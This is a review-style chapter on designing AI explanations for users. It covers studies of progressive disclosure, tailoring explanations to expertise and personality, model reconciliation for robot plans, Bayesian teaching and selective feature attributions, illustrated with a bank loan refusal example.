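A system with several levels can differ from a single short explanation in three ways at once: it offers more content, presents it in a particular order, and lets the user choose how much to read. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to separating these differences.

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports a study of 32 people that tested explanations of the data used to train an AI system. Such an explanation might cover who collected the data, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In the loan example, a summary could say that the model was trained on data about the bank's past customers, and a detailed version could add that few of them were under 25. The study compared summary and detailed explanations, each with and without progressive disclosure.

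The detailed explanations raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Presenting the detail in steps, known as progressive disclosure, did not effectively reduce that effort, which is what designers mainly hope it will do, but it did make people feel that they had learned more. Most of the benefits therefore came from the extra content.

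One reason may be that few people were overloaded to begin with. In a second paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report that even the detailed explanations produced an average load of only 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Progressive disclosure might be more useful when an explanation does overload people.

The reported benefits of detail were also mostly participants' opinions. Anik and Bunt tried to measure understanding by asking participants to list each system's advantages and disadvantages, then checking the lists for accuracy. They consider this a weak test, because someone can name a plausible flaw without understanding the system, and because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. Participants also skipped parts of the detailed explanations, and Anik and Bunt warn that such readers may think they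 understand more than they do. Summaries sometimes left people doubtful instead. Participants made no real decisions, so neither reaction had consequences.

The other experiment tested control over how a system generates explanations, rather than over their level of detail. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues observe that interactive explanations often reveal more than the static ones researchers compare them with. For instance, in a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues, people understood a model better when they could adjust its explanations with sliders, but this may have been because they also saw more information.

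To remove this advantage, Kölmel and colleagues let everyone generate as many explanations as they liked, ten per click. The explanations were counterfactuals, which show small changes to a case that would reverse the model's decision. A counterfactual for the refused loan would be the same applicant with debts at 40% of her income. The 64 participants, all students with technical majors, spent half an hour exploring ten cases with abstract features, A to F, to work out how the features depended on each other, including which ones determined the outcome, F.

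In one group, the settings for generating these were fixed. In another, the system changed the settings at random. People in the third group could use sliders to make the system more or less likely to alter a given feature, or to exclude that feature altogether. The table gives the averages. Higher numbers for mental demand and frustration mean a heavier burden.

| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
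|---|---|---|---|
| Actual understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Perceived understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Control did not improve actual understanding or satisfaction. It increased frustration compared with both other groups, and mental demand compared with the group with fixed settings. People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings, measured by cases opened and explanations generated, but they learned no more. They often used the sliders to exclude features, perhaps to simplify the task.

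Perceived understanding was highest among participants with fixed settings, although they did not understand the model significantly better. Kölmel and colleagues compare this with the illusion of explanatory depth, a tendency to overestimate one's understanding of how complex things work. Alternatively, struggling with the sliders may have made people in the third group underestimate what they had learned.

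With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that giving people control could have raised understanding by up to 0.6 points out of ten or lowered it by up to 1.2. The model was also simple, and everyone did fairly well. Sliders might help more when the model is complicated or when people already have a theory to test. The results also don't show that offering levels of detail would be equally frustrating, since a "more detail" button is much easier to operate than five sliders.

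Neither experiment measured decisions, but Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) did in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They worked alone, with an AI that gave no explanation, or with one that explained itself at several levels of detail. The AI helped either from the start or as a check after the specialist had finished. When it was used as a later check, median performance at identifying disruptions was about 30% better with explanations than without. The specialists took longer this way, and most preferred help from the start.

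Kraft and colleagues compared explanations with no explanations, so we can't attribute the gain to the choice of levels. But the timing of the help made a difference, and most specialists preferred a different arrangement from the one in which explanations helped them most.

The table shows which of the three ingredients helped in each study, and in what sense.

| Study | More content | Better order or timing | Choice |
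|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Improved actual understanding, in very small groups | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lage and colleagues | Slowed people down, with no clear effect on accuracy | Not tested | Not tested |
| Springer and Whittaker | Appealed before use, but only to half of users afterwards | Proposed but not compared | Not tested |
| Chatti and colleagues | Mixed ratings, partly because of poor presentation | Not tested separately | Popular |
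| Anik and Bunt | Raised perceived understanding and trust, at the cost of effort | Raised perceived learning, together with choice | Not tested separately |
| Kölmel and colleagues | Held roughly equal | Not tested | Control over settings added effort without improving understanding |
| Kraft and colleagues | Improved decisions when it came as a later check | Later help made explanations more useful | Not tested |

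The evidence is strongest for including content that answers a question the reader has. The disappointed students in Kizilcec's study, for example, seemed to benefit from a paragraph about the grading procedure but not from the raw grades. People like to choose how much detail they see, but none of these experiments shows that choice alone improves understanding or decisions. The evidence for presenting details in a particular order comes mainly from eight specialists.

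The first level therefore matters most for the bank, since many applicants will never open a second. It should contain the debt figure, the limit, and the warning that a missed payment would also lead to a refusal. The full list of inputs can go behind a link. The music study suggests that applicants would trust the bank somewhat less if it oversimplified the model, and would understand somewhat less if it left out the overall process. A second level lets the bank keep the first short without making it false, and still give the whole process to anyone who asks.

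## Which differences between users matter?

A bank that puts its full list of inputs behind a link lets applicants decide how much to read. To decide for them, it would have to base the decision on something it knew about them, such as their age, personality or experience with loans. Several such traits are related to how well people understand explanations or how much they like them. But tailoring helps only if different people do best with different explanations, so these relationships alone don't justify it.

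### The arithmetic of matching

Suppose researchers test how well novices and experts understand a model after reading explanation A or B. Novices score 70 on average with A and 55 with B, while experts score 60 with A and 75 with B. If half the users are novices and half are experts, giving everyone A or giving everyone B produces an average of 65. Giving A to the novices and B to the experts raises the average to 72.5.

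A real system will sometimes mistake a novice for an expert or the reverse. If it misclassifies 20% of each group, novices average 67 (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55) and experts 72, for an overall average of 69.5. Each mistake lowers a user's score by 15 points, so tailoring helps here as long as the system classifies users more accurately than a coin toss would.

Tailoring is less likely to help when most users are alike. If 90% of them are novices, giving everyone A produces an average of 69, and perfect matching raises it only to 70.5. If the system misclassifies 20% of users, the average falls to 67.5, and the bank would do better to give everyone A. Tailoring would be worthwhile only if the system misclassified fewer than 10% of users.

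The benefit also depends on the pattern of scores. The table compares the original example with two others, again with equal numbers of novices and experts.

| Example | Novices with A | Novices with B | Experts with A | Experts with B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 55 | 60 | 75 | Match (average 72.5) |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 80 | 75 | A for everyone (average 75) |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 70 | 85 | Match (average 77.5) |

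In example 2, experts outscore novices with both explanations, so expertise predicts scores very well. The choice of explanation also affects experts' scores less (5 points) than novices' (15 points), which statisticians call an interaction. But both groups score highest with explanation A, and tailoring helps only when the best explanation for one group is not the best for another, which is called a crossover interaction.

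Researchers could make the opposite mistake in Example 3. If they gave everyone A, novices and experts would both score 70, and the researchers might conclude that expertise made no difference, even though experts would have scored 85 with B. Researchers therefore can't tell whether tailoring would help from a study in which everyone gets the same explanation, whatever they find about traits.

### Traits that predict understanding

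In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues asked 149 people aged 18 to 67 to check online comments that an AI had classified as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME identified the ten words that most influenced the classification. Participants saw these words highlighted, with a bar chart of their weights, and could correct both the weights and the classification. After 20 minutes, they answered 12 questions, worth up to 15 points in total, about how the system worked. The researchers also measured trust, perceived understanding and engagement with the task.

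They then looked for links between these outcomes and eight characteristics: age, gender, experience with AI, and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Only age and openness, which is roughly curiosity about new ideas, were related to actual understanding. Each extra year of age went with a score 0.055 points lower, so a 60-year-old would score about 1.7 points below an otherwise similar 30-year-old. Each extra point on a seven-point openness scale went with a score 0.47 points lower. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

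The result for age (p = 0.005) is more convincing than the one for openness (p = 0.026). Eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 possible relationships, and one or two of them would look significant by chance. The personality questionnaire had only ten items, and Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that it measures openness poorly.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their scores (correlation 0.014), so a system would have learned almost nothing about their understanding by asking them.

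Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they ask whether personalised explanations are a "rabbit hole". Their results suggest that personality is a poor predictor of how well a lay user will understand this kind of explanation. But every participant saw the same kind of explanation, so the study doesn't test tailoring. Older users might have done better with something other than word weights, as in example 1, or the same explanation might have been best at every age, as in example 2. Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which designs would help older people.

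In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) set out to check these findings with better measures. Their study also had 149 participants, who completed a 44-item personality questionnaire and a ten-question test of machine learning knowledge. Participants guessed whether each of eight people from 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, then judged the same people again with a model's predictions and charts of SHAP values. The researchers had chosen borderline cases, and the model was right about only four of the eight.

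Khadar and colleagues looked for linear relationships with demographics, experience and personality separately, and found almost none. Gender had a borderline link with changes in trust (coefficient 3.25, p = 0.05), on a scale where trust could rise or fall by up to 72 points. When they combined the sets of characteristics, each extra right answer on the knowledge test was associated with 0.1 points more confidence in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 6.

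Khadar and colleagues found more relationships in an analysis they call exploratory, which fitted curves instead of straight lines. People who knew more about machine learning were less likely to rely on the model inappropriately. Conscientiousness predicted how much people's confidence changed after getting the AI's help, but the curve rose sharply, dipped and rose again. Neuroticism predicted changes in trust, but the relationship depended on how many hours people had spent on machine learning. Flexible curves fitted to 149 people can easily follow chance variation, so these patterns need testing on new participants before anyone designs a system around them.

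The study also gives a reason not to infer users' knowledge from their experience. People's ratings of their own experience with machine learning correlated only 0.29 with their test scores, so a system that judged knowledge by asking "How experienced are you with AI?" would misclassify many people. Participants who reported more experience were also more likely to say they leaned towards the AI's opinion (correlations of about 0.3), though the AI was no more accurate than chance on these cases.

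Khadar and colleagues blame the field's lack of consistent results on poor measurement. Better questionnaires would help, but they wouldn't show whether tailoring works, because their experiment, like others, gave everyone the same explanations.

### Who takes part in the studies

Both experiments also left out many of the people who might have differed most. Nimmo's participants rated their experience with AI from 0 to 10, and about 95% gave ratings between 1 and 4, so the study had almost no experts. Khadar and colleagues admitted only people who got at least half of the knowledge questions right, which excluded complete novices. These gaps may partly explain why users looked so similar.

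Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) found a similarly narrow range of participants in research on recommender systems. Their review, *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, covers 158 user studies in 124 papers from 2017 to 2022. The typical participant was an educated person in their twenties or thirties who lived in the United States and regularly used recommenders. Of the 7,646 participants whose country the reviewers could determine, 3,381 lived in the US. Few studies included children, older people or people without a university education, and hardly any recruited in Africa or South America.

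Researchers usually describe their participants but seldom check whether different participants respond differently. The table shows the gap for four characteristics.

| Characteristic | Studies that recorded it | Studies that analysed its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 114 | 4 |
| Location | 74 | 1 |
| Education | 51 | 4 |
| Need for cognition | 11 | 8 |

Most of these studies could have compared age groups without collecting new data. One paper that looked at education levels compared undergraduates with graduate students, which provides little evidence about people who left school at 16.

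Wardatzky and colleagues extracted 165 findings about whether a characteristic changed the effect of an explanation, and fewer than half of them reported a difference. No more than five studies had looked at the same characteristic and the same outcome. Only one paper in the collection repeated an earlier study. Unlike the original, it found that extraversion affected how persuasive an explanation was. But its participants came from India and were mostly men, while the original sample was mostly women from other regions, so either difference could explain the different results.

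### What people already know

The evidence for tailoring explanations to prior knowledge is much stronger than the evidence for tailoring them to personality, though most of it comes from teaching. Educational psychologists have found that guidance which helps beginners can hinder advanced learners, which they call the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that strong support reduces the load on a beginner's working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Someone who knows the subject already has the structure this support provides in long-term memory, so the extra guidance may be useless or even harmful to them.

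Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues tested the effect in a 2025 meta-analysis. It combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain blog post for teachers. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support, by about 0.51 standard deviations. Learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse with high support, by about 0.43 standard deviations. This is a crossover, like the one in example 1.

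These averages give a rough idea of how much tailoring might help. Suppose a class contains equal numbers of novices and experts. Compared with giving everyone low support, giving everyone high support would raise average scores by only 0.04 standard deviations, because one group's gains would nearly cancel out the other's losses. Giving each group the level that suits it would raise scores by 0.25. If 20% of each group were misclassified, the gain would be 0.16, still well above either uniform policy.

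AI explanations may not produce gains of that size. Even within education, the effect was strongest in universities and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools. The studies also measured learning, whereas a loan officer may only need to make one good decision. She can also skip a definition she knows, which a student in a class often can't do. Written explanations that include the basics may therefore hinder experts less than the teaching studies imply.

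As Schneider and Handali warn, people have different kinds of expertise, so a designer also has to decide which kinds to consider. A loan officer with 20 years' experience may know nothing about SHAP, and a newly hired data scientist may know nothing about lending. Familiarity with the particular problem is a third kind, and may affect how easily someone trusts a wrong explanation.

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, studied knowledge of AI in particular. They compared 96 students on an AI course with 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. On a five-point test of such knowledge, the students averaged 4.73 and the workers 0.91. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently:

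- One gave reasons in ordinary language.
- One announced each move without a reason, for example "I will move right".
- One displayed only numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible move was.

Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Unlike Nimmo and Khadar, Ehsan and colleagues varied the explanation, so their results can show whether the best explanation differs between groups.

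The robot that gave reasons came first overall among both the students, who had an AI background, and the online workers, who did not. Its rankings did not differ significantly between the groups, but those of the other two robots did. The online workers had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its moves, and the students had about twice the odds of doing so for the robot that displayed numbers. The students even considered the robot that displayed numbers more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. A designer with all three explanations available could still give everyone reasons, though the choice is less clear for the online workers, who ranked reasons significantly above announcements only for friendliness.

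The students' respect for the numbers was also misplaced. The robot did not label them, so nobody could tell what they measured or which number belonged to which move. Ehsan and colleagues found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the students had more of it. If people with AI training are shown more raw numbers because they rank them higher, they might be pleased but learn nothing from them. The study measured only perceptions, and the students may have differed from the online workers in more than their knowledge of AI.

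### Who enjoys thinking hard

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, is the most analyzed personality trait in research on recommender explanations. Only two of the 17 findings about it that Wardatzky and colleagues collected showed an effect. An effect is plausible, since people high in the trait might welcome a complicated explanation that others would ignore. Conati and colleagues have built a tutoring system that adapts to the trait.

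*To Explain or Not to Explain* (Millecamp, Naveed and colleagues, 2019) analysed 291 people's reactions to mock-ups of a recommender for either music or digital cameras. Everyone used a version without explanations and one of three versions with them. The "content" version compared each item's features with the user's preferences. The "collaborative" version showed the ratings and preferences of similar users, and the "hybrid" version added how important each feature was to the user. Every version recommended the same items. Participants rated how well the information supported their decision, how satisfied they were with their choice, and how good the recommendations seemed.

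Need for cognition affected how people responded to the different explanations for music (p = 0.009) but not for cameras (p = 0.65). For music, people with a high need for cognition rated the content version better than other people did. For decision support, the collaborative and hybrid versions did better among people with a low need for cognition.

People with a high need for cognition and people with a low one both gave the collaborative version their highest ratings for decision support. Only the order of the other two versions changed between the groups, much as it did with Ehsan's robots. A music service that wanted to support its listeners' decisions could therefore give all of them the collaborative explanation, without tailoring it.

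The evidence for the interaction is based on little data. The reported statistics suggest that the researchers treated each score on the need-for-cognition scale as a separate category. With only 147 people in the music group, that would leave very few people for each combination of score and explanation. The study also measured only ratings, so it can't show whether anyone chose better music.

The product seems to have mattered at least as much as the person. Camera shoppers were 0.23 points less satisfied with their choice (on a five-point scale) when they saw the content explanation than when they saw none, while music listeners were slightly more satisfied when they saw it. Millecamp and colleagues suggest that an expensive and unfamiliar purchase makes everyone think hard, whatever their usual habits. If so, a bank would learn little from measuring how much its applicants enjoy thinking,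 because most of them would think hard about a loan anyway.

### The lesson of learning styles

Schools have already tried tailoring teaching to learning styles, a difference between pupils that seemed obviously important. The theory sorts pupils into types, such as visual learners, who prefer pictures, and auditory learners, who prefer to listen. Its central claim, the matching hypothesis, is that pupils learn more when teaching suits their type. As with explanations, this requires a crossover, in which visual learners learn more from pictures and auditory learners learn more from listening. If pictures help everyone, that is a reason to use more pictures, not to classify pupils. According to *The persistence of matching teaching and learning styles*, looking for a crossover interaction is the only formal way to test the claim.

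In 2025, John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary reviewed 17 meta-analyses, which covered more than 100,000 students according to the University of Twente's *Why is it time to move beyond Learning Styles?* Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) gives the main results. In studies that tested matching teaching to students' learning styles, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past fewer than 2% of their classmates. In studies that only correlated students' styles with their achievement, the average correlation was 0.24, which by the usual conversion is about half a standard deviation, or roughly 12 times the effect of matching.

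Hattie and O'Leary attribute the gap to correlational studies often confusing learning styles with learning strategies. A pupil who says she learns by drawing diagrams may do well because drawing diagrams is a good way to study, in which case her classmates should try it too. Nimmo's correlation between age and understanding was the same size but negative (−0.24), and it is equally little help in deciding which explanation to show each user.

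Other reviews have found a modest average benefit from matching, but crossovers appeared in only a minority of the outcomes they examined, and many of the underlying studies were weak. Prior knowledge has passed the test that learning styles mostly failed, perhaps because it affects what a learner can understand, while a preferred style may reflect only what feels comfortable.

Designers of AI explanations could easily repeat the schools' mistake, because preferences are simple to collect and people like having them respected. In *User-specific explanations of AI systems attuned to psychological profiles*, Chambers designed a model that fits explanations to a user's neuroticism, extroversion and anxiety about AI, and tested whether its choices matched users' preferences. A match would be a good sign that users will be satisfied, but it wouldn't show whether they understand more or make better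 decisions. People may not even know which explanations work on them. Wardatzky and colleagues describe an experiment with a music recommender in which participants were poor at judging which kind of justification would persuade them most.

A bank that asks each applicant one question could use it to find out whether she knows how the bank calculates her debts as a share of her income. It could put a small chart and a sentence in every letter instead of asking "Do you prefer charts or text?", which would measure something very like a learning style.

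## How can a system work out what a particular user needs to be told?

A bank can find out with one question whether an applicant understands debt ratios, but not which other facts about the model she has missed or got wrong. To explain those, a system needs an estimate of what she believes and a rule for choosing what to tell her. Researchers have developed many of these rules for robots, because a robot's plan often depends on a list of facts that a program can compare with a list of the user's beliefs.

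In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, Shvo and colleagues distinguish a statement that would explain something to a listener from one that the speaker believes would do so. Mary, in their wet-floor example, can't inspect Bob's beliefs, so she tests each possible explanation against what she thinks he believes. She could rely on her own beliefs instead only if she and Bob believed the same things and revised their beliefs in the same way, because anything that explained the wet floor to her would then explain it to him. A system that chooses explanations by its own standards assumes that its users share its beliefs and its way of revising them.

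Mary can also use what she knows about her listeners' beliefs to notice that Bob is missing a fact before he asks about it. If she wants only Bob to work out that the floor is wet, she can tell both housemates that it rained, because Bob knows about the hole and Tom doesn't. Shvo and colleagues deliberately leave open how a machine would store or revise beliefs.

### Correcting the user's map

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model of a task. Such a model lists the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The method starts with the robot's model, the user's model, and a plan that is best according to the robot's model. It then finds the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan best according to the user's model too.

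Suppose a robot takes a 25-metre route through a damaged building, while its user believes routes of 10 and 20 metres are open. Her map is wrong in four places.

| Fact | Robot's map | User's map |
|---|---|---|
| 10-metre route | Blocked | Open |
| 20-metre route | Blocked | Open |
| Storeroom door | Locked | Unlocked |
| Charging point | Ground floor | First floor |

The search starts from the user's map and adds corrections:

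1. With no corrections, the 10-metre route looks best.
2. With one correction, the best she can hope for is still shorter than 25 metres. Closing the 10-metre route leaves the 20-metre one, and any other single correction leaves the 10-metre one.
3. There are six possible pairs of corrections. Only the pair that closes both short routes makes 25 metres the shortest distance.

The robot should therefore tell her about the two closures but not the storeroom or the charging point. If she already knows that the 10-metre route is closed, the search starts from a more accurate map and finds that she needs to hear only about the 20-metre route.

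The number of possible combinations of corrections doubles with each added difference, from 16 with four differences to 1,024 with ten. In one test problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The share of corrections that the user needed also varied. Two or three out of ten were enough in simulated block-stacking problems, whereas some delivery problems required all five.

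The smallest explanation can also stop working once the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm makes it crouch automatically, but the user knows none of this. To explain why it tucks in its arm, the robot only needs to say that moving requires it. If the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, she will wonder why the robot never crouched as a separate step. A longer explanation avoids this by telling her that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch.

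Several explanations may also tie for the fewest corrections. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory, so counting corrections isn't enough to choose between them.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in a follow-up with the same main title. In one study, 27 people looked at robot routes on 12 maps and judged whether each route was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for explanations overwhelmingly answered correctly, which is evidence that they understood them. But when the route was the best one on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The method assumes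 that users can work out the best plan from their own model, and these people apparently weren't sure that they had.

In another study, participants explained routes to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 people without a length limit mostly listed every difference between the maps. Ten others, told to give as little information as possible, mostly gave the smallest set of differences that was enough to explain the route. People can explain the way the method does, but they didn't do so by default, perhaps because the full lists were fairly short.

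In these experiments the robot had exact information about the user's map, because the researchers had drawn it. If a robot wrongly assumes that its user knows about the 10-metre closure, it will mention only the other closure, and she will still think it should have taken the 10-metre route. If it wrongly assumes that she knows about neither closure, she will only hear something she already knew.

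### Matching the level of detail to expertise

Some users have no false belief to correct because they have never thought about the matter. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) represents such a user's knowledge as a copy of the robot's model with some kinds of fact deleted. Different deletions produce a network of possible users, from someone who knows every detail to someone who lacks every detail the designer thinks a user might lack.

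The system places a user in this network by looking at the alternative she suggests. In the researchers' example, a Mars rover returns to base to recharge before it collects a rock sample, which requires a battery level above 75%. An operator asks why it didn't go straight to the rock. The system then follows three steps:

1. It discards every version of the model in which her suggestion would fail, since she evidently thinks it would work.
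2. It looks for facts that would rule out her suggestion in all the remaining versions.
3. It chooses the set that requires the fewest changes to her model.

The operator hears that sampling needs a battery level above 75%, but not what other tasks require. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021), by the same researchers, adds an engineer who asks why the rover didn't recharge from its solar cells on the way. Her question already takes the battery into account, so she needs a more detailed answer.

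The 2018 paper also describes a demonstration in which a real robot was putting away groceries and needed a person to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A novice who asked why would learn that the robot couldn't reach the shelf. An expert who suggested a particular grip would learn that holding the jar low down would make the robot hit the table.

This method needs no questionnaire, and its answer works for every version of the model that fits the user's question. However, the original version assumed that users' knowledge could be incomplete but never false. An engineer who wrongly believes that the battery is full may ask the same question as a novice who has never thought about batteries. According to the 2021 paper, questions are then a poor guide to expertise. The system can still find facts that rule out the engineer's suggestion, but it may choose a simpler level than she needs.

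The 2021 paper's user test covered only part of this. Twenty-eight students played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When they tried an impossible move, half saw an explanation with every detail of the game's rules and half saw a simplified one.

| Measure | Full detail | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 200.9 seconds | 163.5 seconds |
| Overall workload score | 10.1 | 8.4 |
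| Mental demand (weighted) | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The simplified explanations seem to have helped, but the system did not estimate anyone's expertise. The experiment therefore supports giving newcomers less detail, but it is not evidence for matching detail to the individual.

Even a user with the right facts may be unable to work out what follows from them. Sreedharan and colleagues address this in a later paper, *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, by simplifying the model the user has to reason about.

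### Choosing examples that teach

Sometimes a system can't state the relevant facts, because nobody can express an image classifier's reasoning as a short list. It can still show examples of its decisions and let people draw their own conclusions. Bayesian teaching chooses these examples by predicting what a learner would infer from them. The probability of choosing a set of examples *D* to teach a conclusion θ is:

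P(*D* | θ) = P_L(θ | *D*) × P(*D*) ÷ Σ [P_L(θ | *D′*) × P(*D′*)]

Here P_L(θ | *D*) is how strongly a modelled learner would believe θ after seeing *D*, and P(*D*) is the probability of choosing *D* before taking the learner into account. The sum covers every set *D′* the system could have shown, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a loan officer would refuse anyone whose debts exceed 50% of income. She is 80% sure that the bank's model uses the same limit and thinks there is a 20% chance that the limit is 40%, which it actually is. She also thinks that one decision in ten departs from the model's rule, whichever limit it uses. The system can show her one of three past decisions, all about people with clean payment records, and has no prior preference among them.

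| Decision | Her belief in the 40% limit afterwards | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Debts of 30%, approved | 20% | 18% |
| Debts of 46%, refused | 69% | 63% |
| Debts of 60%, refused | 20% | 18% |

The first and last decisions would be the same under either limit, so she learns nothing from them. A refusal at 46% is nine times as likely under the true limit as under hers, so seeing it raises her belief in the true limit to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

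The officer has assumed that the model judges applicants as she does. Yang, Shafto and colleagues call this belief projection and study it in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Their participants predicted how an AI would classify images, with or without examples from its training data. The researchers measured fidelity, which is how well the predictions matched the AI's actual classifications.

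With belief projection, fidelity would be lowest when the AI makes errors on subjects the user knows well. Suppose someone sorts familiar animals into two categories with 90% accuracy and always predicts that the AI will agree with her. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will predict 90% of its correct answers but only 10% of its errors. For unfamiliar animals that she sorts with 60% accuracy, the figures are 60% and 40%.

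Yang and colleagues found higher fidelity when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Examples selected by Bayesian teaching improved people's predictions, and the method could also forecast which examples would improve predictions and which would make them worse. This is evidence of actual understanding, though not of better decisions.

How well the formula works depends on how accurate its model of the learner is. If the loan officer already knows the debt limit but wrongly believes that the AI model allows one missed payment, the refusal at 46% won't correct her mistake. A system that uses the same model of the learner for everyone can't detect this.

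In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) use quizzes to estimate each user's beliefs. Their program starts with a list of ways a robot might behave. It shows the user a situation and asks what she thinks the robot will do, choosing questions whose answers best reveal which behaviour she expects. It then shows her the examples that should most increase her belief in the robot's true behaviour. Because she may misunderstand an example, the program also estimates her chance of understanding one, starting at 50% and then using the share of quiz questions she has answered correctly.

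In a preliminary study, the researchers gave 33 people a description of a robot's goals and tested whether the program could identify that description from their answers to 12 questions. In a rescue task with 24 possible behaviours, it identified the right one for 12 people and a very similar one for seven more. In a navigation task with 32 possible behaviours, it was right for only two people and close for another 12. The participants may have caused some of these failures, since only about half of their answers in the navigation task fitted the description they had received.

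The researchers then taught 30 other people how a robot behaved and told them that a software update might have changed it. They gave half of them personalised examples of the new behaviour and the other half generic ones. The personalised group scored higher on questions about the new behaviour. Both groups took quizzes, so practice from the quizzes can't explain the difference. A rough estimate of someone's beliefs may therefore be good enough to choose useful examples, although there were only 15 people in each group.

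### Filtering feature attributions

A credit model with hundreds of inputs can produce hundreds of feature attributions, and few applicants would read them all. *Selective Explanations* (2023), by Lai and colleagues, shortens such lists using human input. People comment on the model's reasoning in a small set of cases, and the system uses their comments to predict which parts of that reasoning to present in new cases. The selection can follow any of three criteria, which the table applies to loans.

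| Criterion | What stays in the explanation | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Inputs that the recipient considers relevant | The officer sees debts but not the applicant's choice of phone |
| Abnormality | Inputs that the recipient would find unusual | The officer sees a debt ratio far above the average |
| Changeability | Inputs that the recipient thinks someone could change | The applicant sees her debts but not her age |

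An explanation can focus on an abnormal cause, such as the bent rail in Hilton's train crash example. Focusing on factors that can be changed suits someone who plans to apply again, so the system still needs to know the recipient's goal.

Lai and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, participants gave their own input, either by criticising the model's explanations or by giving open-ended answers. In the other, participants saw explanations that reflected the input of a panel of similar people. The selective explanations showed promise in reducing over-reliance, and improved joint decisions and people's opinions of the AI. However, the researchers attribute part of the benefit to being able to give input. Someone who has just written down which of the model's inputs should matter may examine the AI's advice more critically, whatever explanation follows.

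Using a panel saves each new user this work, but the panel may not represent her well. An experienced loan officer might not be shown a detail she wants because a panel of trainees thought it irrelevant. Even with an accurate picture of her preferences, a system can leave out something she needs. If the model gives weight to applicants' postcodes and the officer believes that postcodes shouldn't matter, a relevance filter might hide the postcode from her, although it would be her best reason to question the refusal.

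### Remembering what the user already knows

A household robot sees the same person every day, so it can learn about her without quizzing her. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a robot record evidence that its user shares each fact or rule it relies on. When she asks about something surprising, the robot should mention the fact or rule it has the least evidence that she shares.

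In the paper's example, a robot helps a user bake a birthday cake and then puts it on the patio. She asks why. "Because the cake has to stay cool" would be true but useless, since she already knows that. The paper rates the evidence for each piece of knowledge with up to three stars. The table simplifies the example.

| Knowledge behind the robot's decision | Evidence that the user shares it | Stars |
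|---|---|---|
| This is a cake for later | She told the robot | 3 |
| The kitchen is warm | She has been in the kitchen | 2 |
| Food that doesn't fit in the fridge can go somewhere else cool | She didn't object when the robot did this before | 1 |
| It's cool outside today | None | 0 |

This user expected the robot to put the cake in the hallway, which she thought was just as cool as the patio, so the robot should tell her that it is cool outside. A program that chose the last step in its reasoning would say that it needed an alternative to the fridge, and one that chose the most specific rule would say that the cake was too big for the fridge. Either answer could help a different user, but not this one.

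The memory also lets users correct the robot. A user might know how cool it is outside and still object to keeping food there. If the robot cites the rule it followed, she can tell it to use a different one. Spillner and colleagues suggest that users should be able to change rules about customs, such as where a family eats, but not basic safety rules.

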